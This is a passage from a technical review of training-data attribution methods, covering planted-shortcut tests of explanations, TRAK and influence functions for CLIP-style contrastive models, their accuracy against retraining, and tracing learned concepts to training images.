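To test input attribution, Adebayo and colleagues scored how similar heatmaps were to the ideal explanation, with 1 meaning identical. On tagged images, the shortcut models' heatmaps scored between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the method and the task. For the blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.35. Normal models did not use the tag, but their heatmaps still scored 0.41 to 0.81 against the ideal explanation for it. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

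They also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user has defined with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. Scores for legitimate concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would examine, gave no significant sign that anything was wrong.

### What the training images revealed

Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training images by influence function. They computed influence on a logistic regression trained to imitate the original network, rather than on the network itself, where such estimates can be inaccurate. The regression's inputs were 1,000 numbers summarising each image's activations from all layers, and its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. Representer points and TracIn gave similar rankings, with mean rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76, so the choice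 of influence functions probably did not determine the result.

When the inspector supplied a test image containing the planted cue, more training images with that cue ranked near the top for shortcut models than for normal models. This was true of all three cues, including the blur that the other methods had missed. With ordinary test images, the rankings for shortcut and normal models did not differ significantly.

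That test used the "identical class" metric, which is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class. The metric doesn't measure why the images resemble each other. Suppose that in a normal model, seven of the ten most influential training images for a tagged pre-puberty hand are also pre-puberty hands, for a score of 0.7. In a model that relies only on the tag, all ten might be tagged hands. Every tagged training image is a pre-puberty hand, so the score would rise to 1.0, and the faulty model would look better than the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues observed this effect and warn that the metric can give "illusory confidence in a spurious model".

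The same weakness limits the result for ordinary images. Two rankings can contain the same proportion of pre-puberty hands even if all the hands in one of them have tags. A person looking at the pictures might notice the tags, but the metric would not detect them.

Even an inspector who notices that the influential photographs all show grass can't conclude that the model relies on it. If 97% of the cow photographs in a training set show grass, ten picked at random will all show grass about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), so she should expect such a list even from a model that ignores the background. To learn anything from the list, she has to compare it with the whole training set or with the list for a cow on sand, and she will only think of doing so if she already suspects that the model relies on grass.

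The cause-for-concern measure also assumes that the inspector has only images without the cue. This assumption holds for a hospital that tests a model on its own untagged scans. But when the test set comes from the same source as the training data, most of its images contain the cue, and the inspector has to recognise it as one. A user study would be needed to test whether people can do this.

### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

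Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge a model that identified dog breeds. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. Some saw heatmaps, some concept scores and some influential training images, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. At random, half of the design warned participants about possible spurious signals and half did not. The median ratings were:

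| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw influence rankings gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, whether or not they had received a warning. The control group's median was 4, so the rankings did make people more cautious. But people who saw the rankings also gave the normal model a 3, so the rankings didn't help them tell a faulty model from a sound one.

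Without a warning, users of heatmaps and concept scores rated the shortcut model 3, one point below the normal model. The explanations may have conveyed something, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only warned users of concept scores rejected the shortcut model, with a median rating of 2. They knew there might be a spurious cue, and TCAV scored that cue by name.

The study has weaknesses. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. In the control group, participants with a warning rated the shortcut model higher than the normal one, so a one-point difference between medians may not mean much. A rating also doesn't show whether the participant found the cue, since people can distrust a model for the wrong reason. Still, the result for influence rankings is consistent with the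 experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which students found very few planted words when they had only influential examples to work from.

### The reply: a classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people fail to see it. They also objected to the measures. Adebayo and colleagues had used one kind of similarity for heatmaps and another for rankings, so nobody could compare the two. In a test with artificial explanations of simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of ideal heatmaps. On the cause-for-concern measure, both scored above 0.99. (The real heatmaps in the X-ray experiments had much more varied scores, so the problem may be worse for simple images.)

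Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human inspector with a machine-learning classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, labelled by whether the model had the shortcut. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, for images that were also new to it.

The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier sees equally many explanations from each kind of model, its average loss in bits is

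$$\ell=1-D_{JS}+E\left[D_{KL}\right]$$

$D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the two sets of explanations differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The last term measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible guess. Since this term can't be negative, $1-\ell$ is a lower bound on how much the explanations reveal about the shortcut. In practice the classifiers were often too inaccurate for the loss to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy as the score, where 50% is equal to guessing. A score near 50% could therefore come from a weak classifier or from an uninformative explanation.

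They tested this on two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. With TracIn's influential examples as the explanation, the classifier's accuracy was:

| Dataset | Planted cue | All test images | Images of other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 88.7% | 86.0% |
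| dSprites | Stripe | 88.1% | 82.9% |
| dSprites | Noise | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 67.5% | 61.5% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 70.3% | 64.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to the dispute, because its images had neither the cue nor any connection to the class that carried it. The classifier still did better than chance. For the square in dSprites, the influential examples of shortcut and normal models were almost identical on the cause-for-concern measure, with a similarity of 0.991, yet the classifier told them apart most of the time. Cardozo and colleagues thus have good evidence that explanations can contain traces of the shortcut even when the similarity score is high.

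This answers only part of the objection. Cardozo and colleagues trained the classifier on 140 models with known labels, and they used the same planted cue for training and testing. An engineer with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such collection and could build one only if she knew which cue to plant. The experiment is closer to confirming a suspected shortcut than to discovering an unknown one, although it does show that confirmation can work on images without the cue. The method would also be impractical for large VLMs because it requires training many models, and training even one is expensive.

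Results from influential examples are also harder to interpret because an influence ranking returns training images, and the shortcut and normal models had different training sets. The classifier may therefore have partly detected the altered data, whether or not the model relied on the alteration. Cardozo and colleagues did not test people. They describe the information as often imperceptible to humans, which is consistent with the 200-person study and does not change its practical conclusion.

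### Later tests, and the gap for vision-language models

A newer experiment on text found a similar dependence on prior knowledge. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical phenomenon. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on the full data got right. They therefore had good reason to think the removed sentences had taught the phenomenon, and could check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

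They ranked each training sentence z by the difference between its influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect one:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-)$$

For example, $s^+$ might be "The boy hurt himself" and $s^-$ "The boy hurt herself". In the model with the most training data, when the phenomenon was quantifiers after "there are", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, whereas a simple keyword search reached 100%. Some other high-ranking sentences were still relevant, such as one about a boy who hurt his knee. In tests on facts, about a fifth of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, so the scores may partly favour short and simple examples.

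Sindlinger and colleagues then ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. This worked about as well for two of the four phenomena, but not for reflexive pronouns or for words like "anymore" that need a negation. For those, the investigator needs the contrasting sentence, and she can't write it without knowing which property she is looking for. For the cow model, the equivalent would be two pictures of the same cow, one on grass and one on sand. These results come from a single training run for each amount of data, so another run may give different results.

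Adebayo et al. and Cardozo et al. worked with image classifiers, not VLMs. There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers planted a shortcut in a VLM's training data and checked whether training-data attribution revealed it, or in which people searched for a shortcut without knowing what it was. The closest attribution work is *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which links a VLM's training examples to phrases and image regions, but its stated contributions include neither kind of test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* revealed patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution methods had missed, but in vision models without a text component.

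*Hide and Seek* (2026) ran a related experiment, but it tested concept-based explanations and did not trace anything to training images. One of the methods it examined uses CLIP. It planted a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points. As the block becomes more common and the classifier relies on it more, a good explanation should give less weight to the real concepts in the picture. The range of rates covers the weaker shortcuts that Adebayo and colleagues left out.

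The classifier results are a reason for caution about VLMs, but they can't show how well attribution would work on them. For instance, the identical-class metric has no direct equivalent for training images with free-form captions instead of class labels. A planted-shortcut test would also need influence scores suited to how these models learn. In CLIP, the loss on one image-text pair depends on all the other pairs in the batch, whereas the original influence function is defined for losses computed separately on each training example.

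## Estimating training influence in CLIP, 2023 onward

Removing an image-text pair from CLIP's training data deletes its own term in the loss, but also changes the terms of the other pairs in its batch, because its image and text served as mismatched examples for them. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) points out that the standard derivation of influence functions does not apply here, because a weight on a single term can't represent these changes.

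### Each pair as a match and as a mismatch

Take a batch of three pairs: a cow on a beach, a cow in a pasture and a kitchen. Suppose that the similarities between the beach photograph and the three captions, after CLIP's scaling, are 5, 4 and 0. The model then gives the correct caption a probability of

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+e^4+e^0}=0.727$$

and the loss for finding this photograph's caption is −log 0.727 = 0.318. Without the pasture pair in the batch, the probability would be 0.993 and the loss 0.007. Without the kitchen, the loss would still be 0.313. Nearly all of the beach photograph's loss thus comes from its similarity to the pasture caption, and training pushes the two apart, for example by their scenery.

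Mismatched image-caption pairs can also weaken a shortcut. If a batch contains a photo of an empty meadow and a caption about a cow in a pasture, training pushes the two apart. The meadow's own caption may not mention cows, in which case an investigator who searches only captions containing "cow" will miss the photo. The effect also depends on chance, because the photo and a cow caption must be in the same batch.

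### How TRAK works

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attribution method and applied it to classifiers, language models and CLIP. The method replaces the trained network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good estimate of the effect of leaving out one example.

It first needs a number to explain. For CLIP, this combines the probability $p_1$ of picking the right caption for an image and the probability $p_2$ of picking the right image for the caption, both within a batch:

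$$f=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

The first step is to linearise the model around its final parameters $\theta^*$, so that a small change in the parameters changes f in proportion to its gradient:

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^*)+\nabla f(z;\theta^*)^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The network now behaves like a regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels and words. Each gradient has one entry per model parameter, which is far too many for a regression. The second step shortens each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix P, $\phi(z)=P^{\top}\nabla f(z;\theta^*)$. Random projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, and the regression depends on the gradients only through these dot products. Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for CLIP.

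The third step applies the leave-one-out estimate for logistic regression. In the version for classifiers, the score of training example i for a test example z is

$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example i. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ has the same job as the Hessian in an influence function. A positive score means that the example helped.

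The fourth step repeats the calculation for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and averages the results. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave differently, and no training example explains that difference. Park and colleagues also intend the random subsets to better handle duplicated examples and features that are highly redundant in the training data, such as grass in photographs of cows.

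An optional fifth step sets small scores to zero. This assumes that a prediction depends on only a few training examples, as is often the case. A shortcut learned from ten thousand pasture photographs violates that assumption, so this step could delete the scores that an investigator wants to see.

For CLIP, the regression is also limited because it has one term per training pair, in which that pair is the match. The other pairs in the batch are used to calculate $p_1$ and $p_2$, but the score omits a pair's effect as a mismatch in other pairs' terms. It therefore leaves out most of the empty meadow's effect on the word "cow".

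### Checking scores against retraining

Park and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on whether the top-ranked images look plausible. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures whether attribution scores predict the behaviour of models trained on other selections of the data. The researcher draws m random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, trains a model on each, and records its output for a test example z. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

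$$\text{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\left(\{f(z;\theta^*(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each to average out random variation. On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 trained models scored 0.355. This is far from 1, but it is comparable to the score of an approach that fits the scores directly to the outputs of many thousands of retrained models, and TRAK used less than a hundredth of the computation. The older influence functions and TracIn scored much lower.

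The LDS is a poor measure of how well a method finds shortcuts. If a training set contains 10,000 pasture photographs, a random half of the set will nearly always contain between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. Because this number hardly varies between subsets, a method can score well without being able to predict the effect of removing all the pasture photographs. The LDS is also a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure whether a method predicts the size of effects correctly, which summed influence scores often fail to do. Park and colleagues computed the LDS for four classification tasks, but for CLIP they instead tested their method by removing data and retraining.

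### Removing 400 captioned photographs

For this experiment, Park and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, the batch size was 600, and TRAK used 100 trained models. The targets were 100 random image-caption pairs from the validation set. For each target, they removed the training pairs with the highest scores, retrained from scratch ten times, and measured how far the similarity between the target image and its caption fell. They divided this similarity by the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles across the dataset, so a drop of 1 would span the middle 90% of values.

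Removing the 400 pairs that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36 on average. Removing the target's 400 nearest neighbours, measured by CLIP's image and text similarities, lowered it by 0.11. Removing the 400 pairs chosen by TracIn made no significant difference, which shows that removing 400 pairs has little effect by itself.

This is good evidence that training-data attribution can work on a contrastive vision-language model. But it concerns the link between one image and one caption, while a shortcut is a pattern across many images. To investigate the grass shortcut, a researcher would need to replace f with something like the difference between the "cow" scores for a cow on grass and the same cow on sand. TRAK allows any differentiable output, but this experiment doesn't show how well it would work for that difference.

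### Why similar images need not be influential

In one example from Park and colleagues, the target's nearest neighbour in CLIP's embedding space is a picture of a polar bear, and TRAK gives it a negative score. In another, the target shows giraffes, but its caption doesn't mention them. Its nearest neighbours all show giraffes, while the image-caption pairs that TRAK ranks as most helpful have the phrase "a couple of animals" in their captions and don't necessarily show giraffes.

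The formula for $\tau_i$ gives one reason for the difference. A training example has a large score only if its gradient points in a relevant direction and the model is still unsure about it. Suppose a near copy of the target has an alignment of 0.9, but the model already matches it with a probability of 0.98. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.018. A less similar photograph with an alignment of 0.3 and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.15, about eight times as much. Similarity also doesn't give the sign of the influence. A lookalike with a different caption is a mismatch for the target, so training pushes the two apart.

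Park and colleagues found the same thing in text. They took facts that a language model had learned during fine-tuning, removed training passages chosen in different ways, and repeated the fine-tuning. Removing the passages that TRAK selected lowered the model's accuracy on these facts by 34%, compared with 10% for passages selected by a keyword-based search engine and only 12% for passages annotated as stating the facts. They suggest that the model may combine several facts, or learn from the form of a sentence. For example, it might learn to call people from Korea "Korean" from a sentence about Bulgarians.

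Similarity search remains a common stand-in for attribution because it takes little compute. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes the output of image generators to groups of training images, used average CLIP similarity as a baseline. The baseline was sometimes competitive at ranking the groups but typically worse at identifying the most important one. For a suspected shortcut, a list of similar images is a reasonable starting point, but it can't establish that any of them influenced the model.

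### Influence functions for contrastive losses

Deng, Tang and Ma account for both roles of an example by comparing the whole loss with and without it:

$$\text{VIF}(i)=-\left[\tfrac{1}{n}\nabla^2 L\right]^{-1}\nabla\left(L_{\text{all}}-L_{\text{without }i}\right)$$

The versatile influence function (VIF) uses the difference between a loss that includes example i and one that omits it both as a match and as a mismatch. This difference captures every way the example enters the loss. VIF computes all derivatives on the original model, so it requires no retraining.

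The method worked almost perfectly on a standard model of patient survival, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.997 with retraining on one dataset and 0.943 on another. The only contrastive test used a model much smaller than CLIP, which learned a vector for each member of a karate club from the club's network of friendships. There the correlation with retraining was 0.407. Two rounds of retraining with different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.419 with each other, so the estimate was about as good as it could have been. The low correlation between retraining rounds is more worrying, because it means that the effect of a single example was mostly noise. The method also saved less than half the time, taking 109 minutes compared with 204 for retraining.

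VIF gives one number for the two roles together. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) calculates them separately. The match role is easy, because it consists of the pair's own terms in the loss. For the mismatch role, the method multiplies the pair's contribution to every other term's denominator by a factor $\zeta$ and estimates what happens as $\zeta$ goes from 1 to 0. To a first approximation, the loss on another pair k then falls by

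$$\frac{e^{S_{k,n}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{k,j}}}$$

where $S_{k,n}$ is the similarity between k and the mismatch n. This is the probability of confusing the two. In the batch with the beach cow, it is 0.27 for the pasture pair, close to the exact fall in loss of 0.31, and 0.005 for the kitchen.

The paper prints this fraction upside down, although differentiating its loss function gives the version above. The printed version would be 3.7 for the pasture pair and 204 for the kitchen pair, giving the easiest mismatches the most weight. If the code follows the printed formula, the results for the mismatch role are hard to interpret.

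The researchers fine-tuned a published CLIP model (ViT-B/16) on a small number of images and did not test the influence of pretraining data. They removed 10% of the fine-tuning data, then compared a retrained model with one whose parameters they had adjusted using the influence estimates. After a random removal from Food101, a set of food photographs, the retrained model had an accuracy of 84.93% and the adjusted model 84.87%, and the adjustment took about a tenth as long as retraining. This close match is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because accuracy barely depended on which data they removed. Retraining without the pairs estimated to be most valuable gave 84.80%, which differs from the result for random removal by no more than the variation between runs. On Flowers102, accuracy was slightly higher without the valuable pairs than after random removal.

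In another test, the researchers mislabelled 10% to 30% of the training pairs, and the eight pairs the method ranked most harmful were all mislabelled. Like the earlier tests on wrong labels, this is weak evidence that the method can find the ordinary images behind a shortcut. When the researchers traced the model's mistakes to training images, they found images with a similar shape or texture. They did not remove those images to see whether the mistakes went away, so the images could be similar without having caused the mistakes.

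### How closely the estimates follow retraining

Two studies from 2026 examined the accuracy of attribution in detail. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that, like TracIn, follow a model through its training. They removed one example from a single training step, repeated the remaining steps exactly, and recorded the change in the final loss on a validation example. A standard estimate of this change is

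$$\eta_s\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,g_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on example z at step s, which omits z, and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss at the end of training, after T steps. $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step t, and $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. Each bracket carries the shift caused by omitting z through one later step, and $g_{\text{val}}$ converts the final shift into a change in loss.

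This formula assumes plain gradient descent (SGD), but developers train most modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps separately and carries momentum from one step to the next. Deng, Hu and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the two. The table gives rank correlations with retraining, at the highest and lowest learning rates tested for each model:

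| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
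| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the formula to the optimiser helped in every case. The learning rate mattered at least as much, because the formula relies on each step being tiny and so becomes less accurate as steps get larger. None of these models was a VLM, but the result may help explain why TracIn failed in the CLIP experiment. Park and colleagues trained the CLIP models with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, starting from a learning rate of 0.001.

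The estimated effects on the finished model were also less accurate for examples from early in training, because the error builds up over all the steps that follow. This can make shortcuts hard to trace, since a model may pick up an easy cue such as grass early on, when the pasture photographs have their clearest effect on it.

The other study, the filtering experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues described in the previous section, compared three approximations of influence functions on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, did best on all four grammatical phenomena. The simplest method, which ignores the Hessian and compares gradients directly, was consistently the weakest. For wh-questions and for words like "anymore", at most 51% of the top-ranked sentences contained the target. Both results fall between the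 86% and 30% given earlier for the other two phenomena.

Facts were even harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and these made up at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences. With K-FAC on the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half. These results may not be entirely due to the influence functions, because removing the sentences that mention both halves, along with many that mention only one, lowered accuracy on the facts with enough support in the corpus by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. The model had evidently learned most of what it knew from other sentences, or could guess it.

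The evidence for a shortcut may be equally scattered through the training data. A ranking for the cow model could be full of empty meadows and cows in other settings, and it would be hard to tell whether the method had failed or had correctly found indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues could at least check that their filtering had changed the model's behaviour, but for a VLM the size of CLIP, that check would require another full training run.

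### Attributing to groups

Much of the difficulty comes from estimating the influence of one training example at a time. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue that this may not be meaningful when a dataset has billions of examples, because a model trained without one of them is unlikely to differ measurably from the original. They instead estimate the influence of groups of training examples, and they measure it on any property of the model, such as accuracy on a subgroup, rather than only on the loss for a single test example. This framework suits the study of shortcuts. The pasture photographs can be a group, and the property can be the accuracy gap between cows on grass and cows elsewhere, or a smooth substitute for that gap, since the method needs gradients.

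Grouping saves computation because it requires only one gradient for a group's summed loss, instead of one for each example. If the group fits into a single batch, calculating that gradient takes roughly as long as calculating the gradient for one example. With groups of 1,024 images, Ley and colleagues reduced the time for TracIn on CIFAR-10 from 492 seconds to 35. They used the scores to discard the 75% of training images that seemed least important, and the retrained model had an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 74.4% when they used scores for individual images.

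The way images are grouped affects the results. With random groups of 64 images, the most important groups contained about as many helpful images as harmful ones, and their effects partly cancel out. Grouping images with similar gradients worked best, and the top group then contained only helpful images. Large groups can also hide exceptions. In a test on text, one influence method's score for detecting wrong labels fell from 0.667 for individual examples to 0.508 for groups of 256, which is close to guessing.

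Grouping reduces computation but does not make the estimates more accurate, because a group's influence in this method is still the sum of its members' influences. In the earlier example with ten photographs, that sum predicted only a fifth of the true effect of removing all nine images that taught the shortcut, and calculating it in a single step would give the same number.

If a researcher calculates the gradient for all the pasture photographs in one batch, CLIP's training loss counts them as mismatches for one another. Telling 1,000 cows in pastures apart is a different task from telling a cow apart from kitchens and cars, so the gradient would describe a kind of batch that was rare in training. The calculation has to keep the original mixed batches, which removes part of the saving in computation.

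### What web scale would require

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) considers retraining infeasible for attribution in these models because their pretraining datasets are so large. OpenAI's largest vision-transformer version of CLIP took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. Training 100 such models, the number TRAK used on MS COCO, would take roughly 840 processor-years. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues reduced the number of training runs by replacing 100 separate models with 100 checkpoints from five runs, and the LDS fell only from 0.355 to 0.329. Five runs of CLIP would still take two months on 256 processors.

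Storage is the next obstacle. At 20,000 numbers per pair and four bytes per number, the projected gradients of 400 million pairs take up 32 terabytes for each model or checkpoint. Storing one gradient per group of 1,024 pairs would reduce this to about 31 gigabytes. But every pair would still have to pass through the model, and grouping pairs by similar gradients requires computing each pair's gradient first. Ley and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized datasets and left the billion-example scale to future work.

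Checking the results would take more compute than producing them. Calculating an LDS as Park and colleagues did requires training 500 more models, each on half the data. An investigator who already suspects grass could use less compute by treating all pairs showing grass as one group and training a single model without them. She would first have to find the images showing grass among 400 million, and their captions may not mention it.

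## Tracing a learned concept to training images, 2023 onward

The methods described so far explain a model's outputs, such as its score for a single photograph or caption. An investigator who suspects that a model relies on grass may instead want to know which training images led the model to represent grass. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) tries to answer this kind of question by combining linear probes with TRAK, the attribution method from the CLIP experiment in the previous section.

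### From a prediction to a concept

To attribute a concept, a researcher needs a number that measures it. She can use the output of a linear probe, $g(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b$, keeping w and b fixed once she has fitted them. The network's parameters determine the activations h(x) for an image x, so a change in the training data that shifts the parameters also changes g(x). TRAK can therefore explain g(x) in the same way as it explains a class score. Let $\tau(x,z;g)$ be the score of training image z for the probe's output on image x. The score of z for the concept c is the average over a set of validation images:

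$$\tau_c(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_{\text{val}}}\left[\tau(x,z;g)\right]$$

Averaging helps separate the concept from everything else in a picture. A photograph of a meadow may also show a fence and an evening sky, and some training images will score highly because they share those details. Over many photographs, these incidental matches should mostly cancel out. But averaging can also cancel real effects. A training image that scores +0.3 on half of the validation images and −0.3 on the other half averages zero, the same as an image with no effect.

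The origin of a concept can also differ from the origin of a shortcut. A model might learn to represent grass from lawns and football pitches, and learn from pasture photographs that grass means "cow". To trace that link, the investigator would need a different target, for example

$$r=\mathbb{E}_x\left[s\big(h(x)+\alpha w\big)-s\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

where s is the "cow" score that the later layers compute from the activations, and $\alpha$ sets how far to push them towards grass. A large r means that the model treats grass as evidence of a cow. Attribution methods could explain r as well, but the studies in this section trace concepts, not links of this kind.

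### Removing 10,000 images

Konz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on a random tenth of ImageNet (about 128,000 images), reaching about 45% accuracy. For TRAK, they used 20 networks trained from different random seeds, each with its own probe.

Konz and colleagues studied two concepts. "Snakes" covered ImageNet's 17 snake classes, and they trained the probe for it on 4,374 images, half of them showing snakes. "High-low frequencies" covered places where fine detail borders on a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. For this concept, they picked the images that most strongly activated known detectors of the pattern in another network, using 362 to train the probe and 20 to test it.

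The top-ranked training images looked plausible. For snakes, they showed whole snakes when the probe read a deep layer, and snake-like textures when it read an early one. For high-low frequencies, they included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and the stitching on a baseball. Konz and colleagues also fitted probes that could use only a few activations. For snakes, almost all the images at both ends of the resulting rankings had a honeycomb texture resembling scales. These probes may therefore have learned a shortcut, detecting scaly textures rather than snakes.

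Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-ranked images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes at the layer where both concepts had been easiest to read. Removing the images did not change the probes' accuracy for either concept.

### Diffuse learning or a weak test

Konz and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a network learns a concept from many images, none of which is essential. The attribution scores are consistent with that, since they were mostly similar across the probes' training images.

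The one-parameter cow model from the section on influence functions behaves this way. Its weight w is the average agreement between background and label, so with 10,000 images, 97% of which have a background that agrees with the label, w is 0.94. Deleting 1,000 of the agreeing images lowers w only to 0.933, and deleting half of all the agreeing images lowers it to 0.883. The shortcut disappears only when the agreeing images no longer outnumber the exceptions, which takes 9,400 deletions.

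But the test may also have been too weak to detect a change. Konz and colleagues removed images from the network's training set but not from the probe's, so each new probe still learned from about 2,190 pictures of snakes, even if the network had not seen them. A network that has never trained on snakes may still respond to scales and long curved shapes, which could be enough for a probe to tell snakes from other things. The experiment included no removal that erased a concept, such as deleting every snake, so nobody knows how large a loss the test could detect. For high-low frequencies, the test set had only 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points, and Konz and colleagues attribute the identical scores there to the small test set.

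The ranking may have been poor too. TRAK needs a gradient for each training image, and Konz and colleagues computed it for the task of detecting the concept, using labels from one of their probes. The networks had learned from ImageNet's class labels, so the scores describe a somewhat different kind of training. Konz and colleagues don't report how many of the 10,000 removed images showed snakes. If the ranking had put all the snakes first, the removal would have deleted them all, and the unchanged accuracy would mean that the network didn't need snakes to form the concept.

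An experiment on language models suggests that a ranking of training examples can be right even if removing the top examples makes no lasting difference. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads in small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, it makes B more likely after the next A. The researchers used an influence function whose target was a measure of the head's behaviour, and took gradients only over the head's own parameters.

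Leaving out up to 10% of the training samples, chosen by influence, delayed or suppressed the heads while they were forming. Leaving out random samples had a negligible effect. The models eventually reached similar scores with and without the influential samples, many of which were repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX, so these samples mainly changed how fast the heads developed. Chen and colleagues call the heads a "collective property" of the training data. Konz and colleagues probed only finished networks, so their test would have missed such a delay.

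### Gorillas and a nursing infant

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) traced a concept in a model closer to practical use. They fine-tuned DINOv3, an image model with no text component, using a dataset of 45,232 images of 132 Western lowland gorillas. The fine-tuning taught the model only to tell individual gorillas apart, without labels for sex or age.

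A linear probe could nevertheless predict the animals' sex from the activations, with an AUROC of up to 0.91 on gorillas that neither the model nor the probe had trained on. (AUROC is the measure called AUC in the pneumonia study.) Probes trained on one picture of each of 46 adult gorillas still separated the sexes well.

Nolting and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They used the model to find the other gorilla most similar to the one in a picture, then pushed the activations towards the opposite sex and repeated the search. With a moderate push, 24% of the matches switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Pushing in random directions switched fewer than 4%.

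Nolting and colleagues traced the probe to its training images using representer points, which split its output into a contribution from each image. Blackbacks, males that have not fully matured, were four times as common among the largest contributors as in the training set. They are hard to distinguish from adult females, so they largely determine the probe's boundary between the sexes. But when the researchers removed all pictures of one gorilla at a time and refitted the probe, the AUROC changed by at most 0.016, and some removals improved it.

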